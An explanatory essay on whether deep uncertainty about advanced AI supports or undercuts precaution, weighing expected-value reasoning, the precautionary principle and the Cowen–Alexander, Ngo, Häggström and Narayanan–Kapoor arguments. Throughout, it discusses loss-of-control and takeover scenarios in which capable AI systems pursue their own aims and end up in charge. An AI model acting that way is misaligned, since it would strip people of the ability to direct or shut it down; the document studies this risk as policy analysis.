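# Whether uncertainty about advanced AI argues for or against precaution

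## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Nobody can reliably predict what will happen if companies build AI systems more capable than people. Most participants in the debate accept this but draw opposite conclusions from it. Some conclude that predictions of disaster deserve little weight and that society should carry on as it did with earlier technologies, while others conclude that society should take precautions because nobody can rule disaster out. The economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander had this argument in public in 2023.

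The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, calls governments' version of this puzzle an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society open to serious harm.

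### The danger in question and the state of the technology

The danger at issue is loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines this as scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition covers one system or many, and both accidents and deliberate acts, such as a decision to release AI systems that pursue goals on their own. It also covers AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a looser test: people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This includes episodes from which people recover. The worst cases would amount to an existential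 catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is. According to an account of the 2026 safety report by ASIS, an association of security professionals, some experts call it implausible and others find it likely enough to worry about.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results,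 and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. AI also appears to be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at roughly twice its earlier pace.

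### Humility, credence and expected value

Epistemic humility means holding beliefs no more firmly than one's evidence and abilities warrant. It applies to comforting beliefs as much as to alarming ones, and a person with excellent evidence can be humble and still nearly certain.

Philosophers and forecasters use the word credence for the probability a person gives to a claim, which measures how strongly they believe it. Someone who would take either side of an even bet on rain tomorrow has a credence of about 50 percent in rain.

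Credences guide choices through expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town faces a 1 percent chance of a flood that would do $500 million of damage, and a levee costing $2 million would prevent all of it. Without the levee the expected loss is 1 percent of $500 million, which is $5 million. The levee costs less than that, so by this standard the town should build it, even though the flood will probably never come. At a 0.1 percent chance the expected loss falls to $500,000 and the levee is a poor buy. In general a precaution pays when

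p × e × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm, e the share of the harm that the precaution prevents, L the size of the loss, and C the full cost of the precaution, including any damage it does and any benefit it blocks. The levee breaks even at a flood probability of 0.4 percent.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The town can estimate the probability it needs from a century of river records, but there is no such record for advanced AI. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction between these two situations. He used "risk" when we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" when we do not, generally because the situation is too unusual to group with others. A fire insurer cannot tell which houses will burn this year, but it knows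 roughly how many will and can pool the losses. We have no comparable group for advanced AI, because we know of no civilisation that has built machines more capable than itself.

Knight thought the difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty should change how people act only in some cases. When someone judges a single case on its own merits, he wrote, "there is no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty", because the person turns an opinion into rough odds and acts on those. The distinction matters when there are many cases, since grouping them lets errors cancel. Knight doubted that an intelligent person treats many decisions as wholly isolated, but he made an exception for a decision that stakes one's whole fortune or life. A choice about a technology that might end human control of the future looks much like that exception. If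 so, Knight's distinction alone supports neither going ahead nor holding back.

Policy analysts now use a broader term. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people cannot agree on, or justify, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American policy research organisation, lists three things that experts or stakeholders may not know or agree on:

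- which model describes how the system works
- which probabilities to give its key variables
- how to value the different outcomes

Advanced AI has all three problems. People dispute how greater capability would turn into power over events, and how to weigh a small chance of ruin against large and likely benefits. The probabilities are also hard to estimate. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, the psychologist David Mandel (2023) observes that there is no good reference class, meaning a set of past cases that can be used to estimate the probability of a new one. He adds that both sides therefore rely on loose analogies, and that anyone who computes expected values for such risks can have little or no confidence in the results.

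People can still make decisions under deep uncertainty. RAND's analysts look for policies that do tolerably well across many possible futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely one, and they say experts can be "humble in what they know yet confident in their recommendations". Other rules, such as maximin (choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad), also do without probabilities, but they have drawbacks.

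### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is the best-known policy response to missing knowledge. It is a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Its best-known versions come from environmental policy and differ greatly in strength.

The standard weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". This removes an excuse for delay, but it does not oblige anyone to act against every conceivable danger, because the threat must be grave and the measure cost-effective. A government that applied Principle 15 to AI would still have to do something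 like the town's calculation, and might decide to do nothing.

The strong version dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at the Wingspread centre in Racine, Wisconsin. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. This sentence omits Rio's words "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective". The statement also requires the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, to bear the burden of proof, which Principle 15 does not. Small edits can turn one version into the other. *We support the precautionary principle* (2001), by the American environmental group Sierra Club, keeps nearly all of Rio's sentence but deletes "cost-effective" and first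 demands that proponents prove their activity harmless.

The burden of proof determines who gains from doubt. *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), published by the meeting's convener, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), reports that participants objected that existing policies favour a new product while its safety is in doubt, even though it may later prove harmful. Under such policies, an AI system goes ahead unless a regulator can show that it is dangerous, whereas under the Wingspread rule the developer must hold back until it can show that the system is safe. If neither can show anything, the choice of rule decides the outcome. Some disputes that seem to be about how much people know about AI are therefore about who should lose when people know little. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, considered applying the principle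 to AI and concluded that a decision would still require comparing risks and benefits, and that the principle would not make that comparison any more certain.

### How much precaution

Both versions leave open what the precaution should be. Here, precautionary action means any costly step taken against a harm before the harm is established, from funding research to halting development. These steps differ so much in cost that a single answer for or against "precaution" makes little sense. Besides building a levee, the town by the river could install a gauge that gives a few hours' warning, enough for residents to prevent 4 percent of the damage, or it could move to higher ground.

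| Measure | Cost | Share of damage prevented | Pays if the chance of flood exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| River gauge | $20,000 | 4% | 0.1% |
| Levee | $2 million | 100% | 0.4% |
| Moving the town | $100 million | 100% | 20% |

Two residents who put the chance of a flood at 0.2 percent and 1 percent will disagree about the levee, but both will support the gauge and refuse to move. For AI, the least burdensome measures include research on how to keep capable systems under control and tests of models before release. Duties to report accidents, licences for developers and limits on the size of systems are more burdensome. A halt is the most burdensome, partly because it would give up whatever good the halted systems would have done. Bengio and colleagues mention that AI already has useful applications in healthcare, scientific research and education. Nobody can calculate break-even points for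 AI as precisely as for a flood, because people disagree about the size of the loss and how much of it any measure would prevent. Still, a measure that does some good and imposes little burden is justified at a much lower probability of catastrophe than a halt is.

### What there is to be humble about

The claim "We should be humble about AI" is incomplete until the speaker says what exactly we should be humble about. The speaker could mean at least four things, and they affect different parts of the town's calculation.

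The most familiar is the forecast, a claim about what will happen and when. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The new estimate was imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might have barely improved on the earlier five hours or already far exceeded her forecast for the end of the year. Progress could be faster or slower than a forecast like this one predicts.

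A person may instead offer only a probability, and then doubt that probability. Knight distinguished estimating the odds of an event from judging how far to trust the estimate. The same distinction applies to METR's study of Anthropic, although the study estimated a rate, not a probability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, gives the range around METR's twofold figure as about 1.3 to 3. METR reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain how to interpret the evidence, much of which allowed several readings. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders are poorly placed to check the figure. Doubt of this kind makes a number vaguer, but people disagree about whether it should also make the number smaller.

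The effects of intervening are also uncertain. The levee may fail, or it may push the water into the next town. Mandel, who takes the danger from AI seriously, warns that an overly cautious civilisation could block technology it would later need to avoid extinction from another cause, and that excessive fear could bring on the decline it was meant to prevent. In the formula, these doubts lower e or raise C. They can make a precaution not worth taking even when the danger is real and everyone agrees on its probability.

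Finally, people can be uncertain about their own reasoning. An argument may contain a false premise, a missing step or an arithmetic mistake that its author cannot see, and the chance of this is called model error. Suppose the town's engineer calculates a flood risk of 1 percent, and there is a one in ten chance that her model is wrong. The overall risk then depends on how likely a flood is if the model is wrong. If that likelihood is 5 percent, the overall risk rises to 1.4 percent. If it is zero, the overall risk falls to 0.9 percent. The town therefore cannot work out whether to raise or lower its estimate just from knowing that she might be mistaken.

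Much of the disagreement over AI comes from people doubting different items on this list. Those who would carry on tend to doubt the forecast of catastrophe and the long argument behind it, but trust the record of earlier technologies. Those who want precautions tend to doubt any assurance that things will go well, and often say less about whether the precautions would work. A critic of AI regulation may grant that catastrophe is possible but direct most of their doubt at the regulation. The same amount of doubt can affect the case for precaution differently depending on what is doubted. If the town comes to think its levee would prevent only half the damage, the chance of a flood must be 0.8 percent instead of 0.4 before building makes sense, but if it comes to distrust its engineer, the case for building may grow stronger.

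## The view that unpredictability should lower our fear of catastrophe

Tyler Cowen doubts the claim that AI has a high chance of destroying humanity, as well as the long argument behind it, and he thinks this doubt should leave people less afraid. Cowen (2023) made the case in a March essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He still expects AI to overturn much of ordinary life and cause many bad disruptions, but he thinks the good will considerably outweigh the bad.

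### From unpredictability to agnosticism

Cowen writes that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuel use had any real idea of the changes they would bring. The printing press enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions. It also led to the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and perhaps to Europe's wars of religion, yet he thinks anyone replaying history would take the press "in a heartbeat". He concludes that people can forecast a radical technology's short-run effects, though imperfectly, but nobody is good at forecasting its medium- or long-run effects. He applies this equally to the pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky and to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

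In these cases people foresaw neither the harms nor the benefits. Someone in 1450 who said that printing would do more good than harm would have been guessing, and we know the guess was right only in hindsight. The record also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would have been left to record it. The history therefore supports Cowen's claim about forecasting better than it supports any expectation that AI will turn out well.

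Cowen reasons from the failure of forecasts to "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas. When someone argues that AGI will probably kill everyone, he thinks it is a mistake to answer on that person's terms. He grants that catastrophe is possible, but calls it a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine, and says its place among them "simply should not impress you very much".

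He also thinks that prolonged debate misleads participants by giving them "an illusion of predictability". He is especially wary of nine-part arguments built on concepts from LessWrong, an online forum where people have debated AI catastrophe for years. There is some mathematical basis for this wariness. If each of nine steps has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument has only a 39 percent chance of being true. At 80 percent a step, the chance falls to 13 percent. Someone who has known the argument for years may find every step obvious and never multiply the probabilities.

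Cowen adds that destruction is easier to describe than survival. A writer can describe a flood drowning a town in one sentence, but explaining how the town gets through the next fifty years would mean listing thousands of repairs, purchases and compromises that nobody has thought of yet. Anyone who judges an outcome's probability by how easy it is to describe will therefore overestimate the chance of destruction. Cowen appeals to the reader's "inner Hayekian", a reference to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets depend on knowledge that no single person has. On that view, a person's inability to see how society will hold together is little evidence about whether it will.

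Both biases are plausible, and anyone who reached 90 percent through a long chain of reasoning has grounds to lower that estimate, though it is unclear by how much. A flawed step defeats one argument, but other routes may lead to the same disaster. Cowen also relies on the premise that it is easier to destroy than to create, which is true of the world as well as of stories. Towns survive largely because people maintain them, and the dispute is over whether AI systems more capable than people would do similar work on our behalf.

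### The plane and the end of stasis

Cowen's case for acting despite his agnosticism depends on the premise, which critics often leave out, that people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do. He imagines readers asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain about whether it could land, and replies that nobody can stay on the ground. Most Americans alive today, he says, have known only American dominance, relative physical safety and an absence of radical technological change. AI is ending the technological calm, and in 2023 he thought American dominance was under strain too. So "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table", and he would have people ask whether they get anything in return for the uncertainty.

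He thinks they would, and his advice is to "take the plunge". He argues that more intelligence, freely available, would bring immense benefits, could help with other existential risks and might prolong American dominance. If the United States waited, in his view, it could end up with a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He sees no prospect of an international agreement, given that countries cannot revive the World Trade Organization or end the war in Ukraine. He also doubts that a civilisation without the confidence to face more intelligence would last long.

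The essay's argument does not require catastrophe to be unlikely, because a large risk can be worth taking if the alternative is worse. A passenger might board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing if the airport were on fire. Cowen objects to stopping or slowing AI development, but he supports some precautions. He favours constructive work on alignment, as a way of improving AI like any other technology, and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

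### Cowen's other statements

Cowen has not always argued from agnosticism. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, a post on a Stanford literary blog, reproduces part of an interview he gave before GPT-4 came out. In it, he said he saw no evidence for an AI takeover, because a language model "doesn't think" and does not interact with the physical world in a way that would allow one. This claim about what AI can do has held up less well than his agnosticism, now that METR tests AI agents on software tasks that take skilled people many hours. In the same interview he predicted that AI would write about half of all computer code within two years or so, so he is evidently willing to make short-term forecasts.

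Two months after the essay, Cowen stressed the burden of proof. According to the programme summary he shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he thinks people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to limit freedom and empower the state to reduce a risk that is "far from certain".

In 2026 Cowen has mostly returned to the question of options. In *AI With a Western Soul*, an interview with Sullivan and Finer (2026), he said that the smartest AIs are very Western, and that if everyone uses them this is arguably the largest soft-power victory in history. *Tyler Cowen*, The Free Press' list of his columns, summarizes his March column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* as saying that governments may be tempted to put brakes on AI but America's enemies will not. In a passage from Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), also from March, he wrote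 that the biggest risk comes from the government with the most powerful AI, which might itself become "the bad guy", and he included the United States in the warning. By the summer, he answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI.

He has also asked people who fear AI to back their fear with predictions that an investor could use. The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied in September, in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), that the investment advice he had heard from such people was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that it has a nontrivial chance of causing extinction, but the transformation matters more to an investor. Six days later, Cowen linked to a rejoinder in *Wednesday assorted links* (2026) that interest rates on bonds would "go to the moon" if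 investors really expected an all-or-nothing outcome, because nobody would lend at 5 percent when the possible outcomes were default and soaring stocks.

Bond prices are a limited test of whether investors expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Suppose investors put the chance of extinction at 1 percent a year, or nearly 10 percent over a decade. Lenders would want about one extra percentage point of interest to compensate, and ordinary shifts in inflation or government borrowing could easily hide that difference. Moderate interest rates suggest that investors do not expect near-certain ruin soon, but they are compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming. Cowen's own view that nobody can foresee what AI will do weakens the test further, because it applies to bond traders too.

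### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered the essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" stands for Marginal Revolution). The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy is his name for reasoning that because nobody has any idea how a situation will go, it will be fine. He thought people had made the same mistake for years about the timing of AI, assuming that because they did not know when highly capable systems would come, they would not come soon. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent, so he too expected humanity to survive, but he said the argument would still be bad even if the outcome were perfect.

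Alexander's description of Cowen is only partly fair. He quotes the passages on agnosticism and the call to take the plunge, but not the passage between them about the plane and the end of stasis. Without it, Cowen seems to go straight from "nobody knows" to "go ahead". The description does fit one step of the essay, where Cowen goes from saying that nobody can foresee the future to saying that catastrophe in particular is distant. Alexander tried three versions of that step and had trouble finding a strong one.

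#### A low base rate

One could argue that because things very rarely kill everyone, humanity should assume the risk is low unless it has strong reasons to think otherwise, which an uncertain situation cannot supply. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, and few people would take this as a reason to relax. There is no base rate for such arrivals, he points out, because none has ever happened, and the same is true of building AI more capable than people.

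The risk can be estimated from past cases, but the estimate depends on which cases are chosen. Alexander offers two reference classes. None of about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near 0 percent. He also counts about a dozen occasions on which one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a rate near 100 percent. LessWrong users call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

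His second class is weak because many of those older species may have evolved into their successors instead of being wiped out by them, and none of them designed its successor or could test it first. The class of inventions is weak for a different reason: a printing press has no aims and cannot act against its owner. Cowen could reasonably say that inventions are still the better comparison, but he would have to be very sure of that to reach a low number. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a rate from a short record, adds one to the number of times the event happened and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second. It gives about 1 percent for the inventions and 93 percent for the species. Someone who puts 90 percent of their confidence in the inventions and 10 percent in the species gets roughly 10 percent. Even at 99 to 1 the answer is about 2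 percent, twice what the inventions alone would give.

#### Many scenarios

Alexander also considers whether Cowen means that the future could go in, say, a hundred ways, and that extinction has a 1 percent chance because it is only one of them. The aliens on the starship might be peaceful, or long dead, or missionaries, or looking for uranium. Someone could push the estimated danger below half a percent by inventing more stories, without learning anything about the ship. Alexander objects that the list treats its items as equally specific and equally likely when they are neither.

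This version relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favor one over another. The principle works for dice because a die's six faces are physically alike, so there is one natural way to divide the outcomes. The future of AI has no such natural division, so the probabilities depend on how someone chooses to list the outcomes.

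| How the futures are divided | Chance of losing control, if each counts equally |
|---|---|
| One hundred scenarios, in one of which people lose control | 1% |
| Governments keep control; companies keep it; the public keeps it; people lose it | 25% |
| People keep control; people lose it | 50% |
| People keep control; they lose it to one system; they lose it to many systems | 67% |

All four divisions are legitimate, and a person who knew nothing about AI would have no reason to prefer one to another. Ignorance therefore cannot justify Cowen's low figure or a high one. Alexander is wrong to write that anyone totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 percent. Consider three statements: that people will keep control of AI, that they will lose it to one system, and that they will lose it to many. Exactly one of these will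 come true, so their probabilities must add up to 100 percent, but under his rule they add up to 150. He is right that choosing any other figure requires a reason, but choosing 50 percent requires one too.

Cowen's essay says only that every specific scenario is unlikely, which is true of good futures as well as bad ones and does not require equal probabilities. But it does not follow that catastrophe as a whole is unlikely. Suppose there are fifty mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.5 percent. A sceptic could correctly call every one of them far-fetched, yet the chance that one of them happens is 50 times 0.5 percent, or 25 percent. If the routes are instead independent, so that more than one could occur, the chance of at least one is slightly lower, at about 22 percent.

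Many people who fear AI say that their prediction is of this collective kind. They claim that systems much more capable than people, with aims that differ from ours, would end up in charge by one route or another, but they do not claim to know how events will unfold. Similarly, a weak chess player can be confident of losing to a champion without being able to predict a single move. Cowen can reply that the chess player knows the champion wants to win, whereas the claim about AI depends on a theory he distrusts about what future systems will want. That reply is fair, but it brings the argument back to the evidence for the theory, which he had hoped to avoid discussing.

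#### No proof

The last version is a rule that anything nobody can prove has a probability of zero. Alexander responds with an example from the early coronavirus pandemic. When people worried that the virus might spread from person to person, he recalls, doctors found no study on the question and announced that there was "no evidence" of such spread, though there was no evidence against it either. People who found the lack of a study reassuring then argued against quarantines, but the virus turned out to spread easily between people.

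The phrase "no evidence" covers two situations. If researchers have searched where they would expect to find signs of a danger and have found none, the danger becomes less likely. If nobody has looked, or nobody could yet have seen anything, the probability doesn't change. Alexander contrasts the starship with an untested cancer drug. He would bet against the drug even without a trial because most substances do not cure cancer, but there is no comparable record for the starship.

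A rule about proof can still make sense as a rule about who must justify an action, as the Wingspread participants understood. Cowen may well think that a government should not restrict anyone's freedom until it has a convincing case, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a more careful version of that principle. Someone who holds it can object that a restriction has not been justified while admitting that the danger may be large, but cannot use the principle to argue that the danger is small.

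### Ngo on how to report a belief

Alexander gave a probability and demanded one from Cowen. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) thought that demands like this often lead people to argue about the wrong thing. He distinguished two conventions for talking about unprecedented events. People who follow "inside view norms" report what their own model of the world implies. People who follow "Knightian norms" first adjust that result for flaws and gaps they cannot identify in the model. The name refers to Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty, but Ngo also includes outcomes that nobody has imagined, and one commenter suggested "model error" as a better name.

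Ngo gives the example of someone who cannot imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate. That person might put the chance of cooperation near zero under inside view norms, but at 10, 20 or 30 percent under Knightian norms, because they know their imagination is a poor guide to aliens. So the adjustment can raise a probability as well as lower it.

Ngo defends the adjustment by arguing that a question itself can be flawed in three ways. It may be ambiguous. A person a century ago who asked whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years could not have said whether a world of digital people counts as extinction. The question may rest on a mistake, like asking how much phlogiston weighs. Or the asker may be unable to conceive of the answer. Someone two hundred years ago who wondered which science would be moving fastest in 2023 would have considered every science they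 knew and missed computer science. Ngo suggests dividing one's answer into shares for "yes", "no" and Knightian uncertainty. The size of the last share should depend on the kind of evidence behind the model, such as how many successful predictions its owner has made.

On this account, much of the hostility between the two camps is miscommunication. A worried person says they are 90 percent confident of catastrophe, meaning that they see few ways to survive under their model. A listener who assumes the figure already allows for unknown gaps in that model hears a claim to superhuman foresight and stops listening. Ngo recommends saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" instead, so that the two can discuss those paths.

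Ngo also describes a habit similar to what Alexander complained about. People often add the share for Knightian uncertainty to "false" because they assume that whoever says "true" has the burden of proof. Ngo admits to doing this himself and calls it unprincipled. Suppose someone assigns 30 percent to catastrophe, 20 percent to no catastrophe and 50 percent to uncertainty. With the same knowledge, they will report a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if they think the worriers must prove their case, but 80 percent if they think the developers must prove theirs.

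One commenter under Ngo's post pointed out that, as with the town's engineer, distrusting a model lowers the estimate of risk only if the fallback view is more reassuring. Another doubted that Cowen's quarrel with Yudkowsky was a misunderstanding. This commenter took Cowen's main claim to be that our civilisation depends on taking an optimistic view of unknowns and letting people act on their own judgement, and that we should keep doing what has worked. This is a better argument than any of the three that Alexander tried, because it defends a general policy by its results and requires no estimate of what AI will do. Its weakness is that the policy might not work for a technology whose first serious failure might be final.

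### Häggström and Hattiangadi

In November 2026, two colleagues at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm disagreed over a stronger claim, that AI smarter than people is too speculative to worry about at all. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes at length from a video by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi and replies to it.

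Hattiangadi sets aside misuse and accidents, and argues that the other doom scenarios require AI to become smarter than us. She says the people who expect this by 2030 rely on recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will build better AI systems, which will build still better ones. But she argues that nobody can say exactly what operations would let a machine build something smarter than us, because anyone who knew would have done it already. She concludes that the prediction is "purely speculative" and that there is "no rational basis for concern".

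Häggström finds Hattiangadi's conclusion ambiguous. She might mean that the probability of such AI by 2030 is insignificant, or that we should ignore the possibility however probable it is. He thinks the argument fails either way because the only fact it uses about AI is that the technology does not exist yet, so it would apply equally to every future invention. It would leave no rational basis for economists' long-run growth forecasts, which assume new technology, or for the warning about atomic weapons that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Häggström likes a related remark by the essayist Nassim Taleb, that a Stone Age forecaster able to predict the wheel would already know how to build one. But he says Taleb was recommending humility about predictions, whereas Hattiangadi uses the same idea to dismiss a danger altogether.

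Her premise about operations is also doubtful. Engineers can build a system that solves a problem without knowing how it will do so. By training neural networks on data and keeping what works, they have produced programs that beat every human at chess and Go, though they cannot write down how the programs choose their moves. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) argues from the trend in AI abilities. GPT-3 failed at problems as simple as adding one trophy to two, and an internal OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous and previously open question about the flow of fluids. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect it to do so just below human ability. METR's study of Anthropic also provides some empirical support for the idea of self-improvement, though nobody knows how far the process will go.

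Hattiangadi's doubt about the date is easier to defend. A person can think that smarter-than-human AI is possible and still find no good grounds for calling it likely by 2030. Häggström does not try to settle this and refers readers to the technical literature on automated AI research. But smarter-than-human AI can warrant concern even if it is not likely by 2030, just as the town's levee was worth building against a flood that would probably never come.

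Häggström also argues that if people refuse to think about technologies before they exist, they are left with trial and error. He grants that this approach has served humanity well, because when an inventor died in a crash or an explosion, others could learn from it and improve the design. But he warns that with a superintelligent AI that does not share human values, there might be nobody left to improve it. His objection depends on the claim that AI's failures could be both sudden and total, and someone who expects a series of smaller accidents first will find trial and error more attractive. The disagreement is then about what kind of failure to expect, which agnosticism cannot settle.

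### What remains of Cowen's case

Given the arguments about probability, Cowen's advice about overconfidence is still good, but it doesn't justify a low estimate of the risk. His claim that people cannot keep things as they are is stronger, because none of these objections applies to it. That claim can greatly affect how much restraint achieves. Suppose a country believes that building advanced AI at full speed carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If holding back would eliminate the risk, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. But if rivals would build the same systems anyway, with an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and other dangers that AI might have averted add another 1 percent, holding back would lower it by only one point. That might not justify what the country gives up, even though its estimate of the danger from building at full speed is the same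 in both cases.

The result depends on what the rivals would do. If they also slowed down, and the total risk under restraint fell to 3 percent, holding back would cut the risk by seven percentage points. Cowen's belief that they would not slow down and his view that "not much" could slow AI are both forecasts about politics over several years, so his own warnings about the medium run apply to them. He may be right, but he needs evidence about governments and companies to show it.

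Even if AI development cannot stand still, it also does not have to go at full speed, just as passengers who have to fly can still have the plane inspected or take a later one. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he does not know how worried he ought to be. Given the stakes, he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the problem. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. Gowers is as uncertain as Cowen, and both support this kind of research. They can agree on it because it does not require anyone to stop building AI. Cowen is right that people who disagree about slowing down must compare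 it with the futures actually available, whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent or 33 percent.

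## The view that weak evidence cannot justify restricting AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, share Cowen's distrust of long-range forecasts. Cowen thinks catastrophe is a distant possibility and would go ahead, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has good grounds for any particular estimate of extinction risk, so governments should not limit people's freedom based on one. They do not claim that AI is safe, and someone who privately puts the risk at 10 percent could accept their argument, because it concerns what a government may do with such an estimate.

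Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby owes nobody an explanation, since anyone can decline the bet. People cannot decline a law, so a government that restricts them because of a forecast has to explain the forecast, and it can only pass on the explanation the forecaster gave. The paper's example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and run. Companies and users who benefit from open models would have to give them up because of a danger that might not exist.

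### Three ways to support a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic: pointing to similar past cases, calculating from a reliable theory, or asking for trust in their own judgement.

Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases. An insurer's estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, but that variation is acceptable. Political events are harder to match with past cases. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that when Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, one could class the event as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far more unusual than that. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many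 people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) or would lose control of it.

Theory helps researchers estimate the risk from large asteroid impacts, even though nobody has seen one. Astronomers can extrapolate their frequency from thousands of observed small impacts, and data from nuclear tests help researchers calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has comparable laws for AI. Some forecasters have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but those estimates do not cover whether people would stay in control.

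In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a "Swiss cheese" model, in which disaster happens only if every layer of protection fails. He argues that a person with no reason to favour any outcome should think doom more probable than it first appears, because of how the layers are related. So even people who admit to knowing nothing can get different probabilities from the same model, depending on how they interpret its structure.

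That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower ones from experienced forecasters, even after months of argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say the participants' written reasons were mostly the sort of speculation anyone might offer.

These criticisms are strong objections to precise estimates, but they apply equally to low ones. A forecaster who said 0.01 percent could not justify it to a sceptic either, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives no reason to prefer that number to 10 percent.

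### The forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

Even if a forecaster cannot explain an estimate, people might trust it because the forecaster has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record is no reason to trust forecasts of very rare events.

Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, each predict a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1 percent, in which case G reports 1 percent. If an event has a one in a million chance, G therefore overstates its probability by a factor of 10,000.

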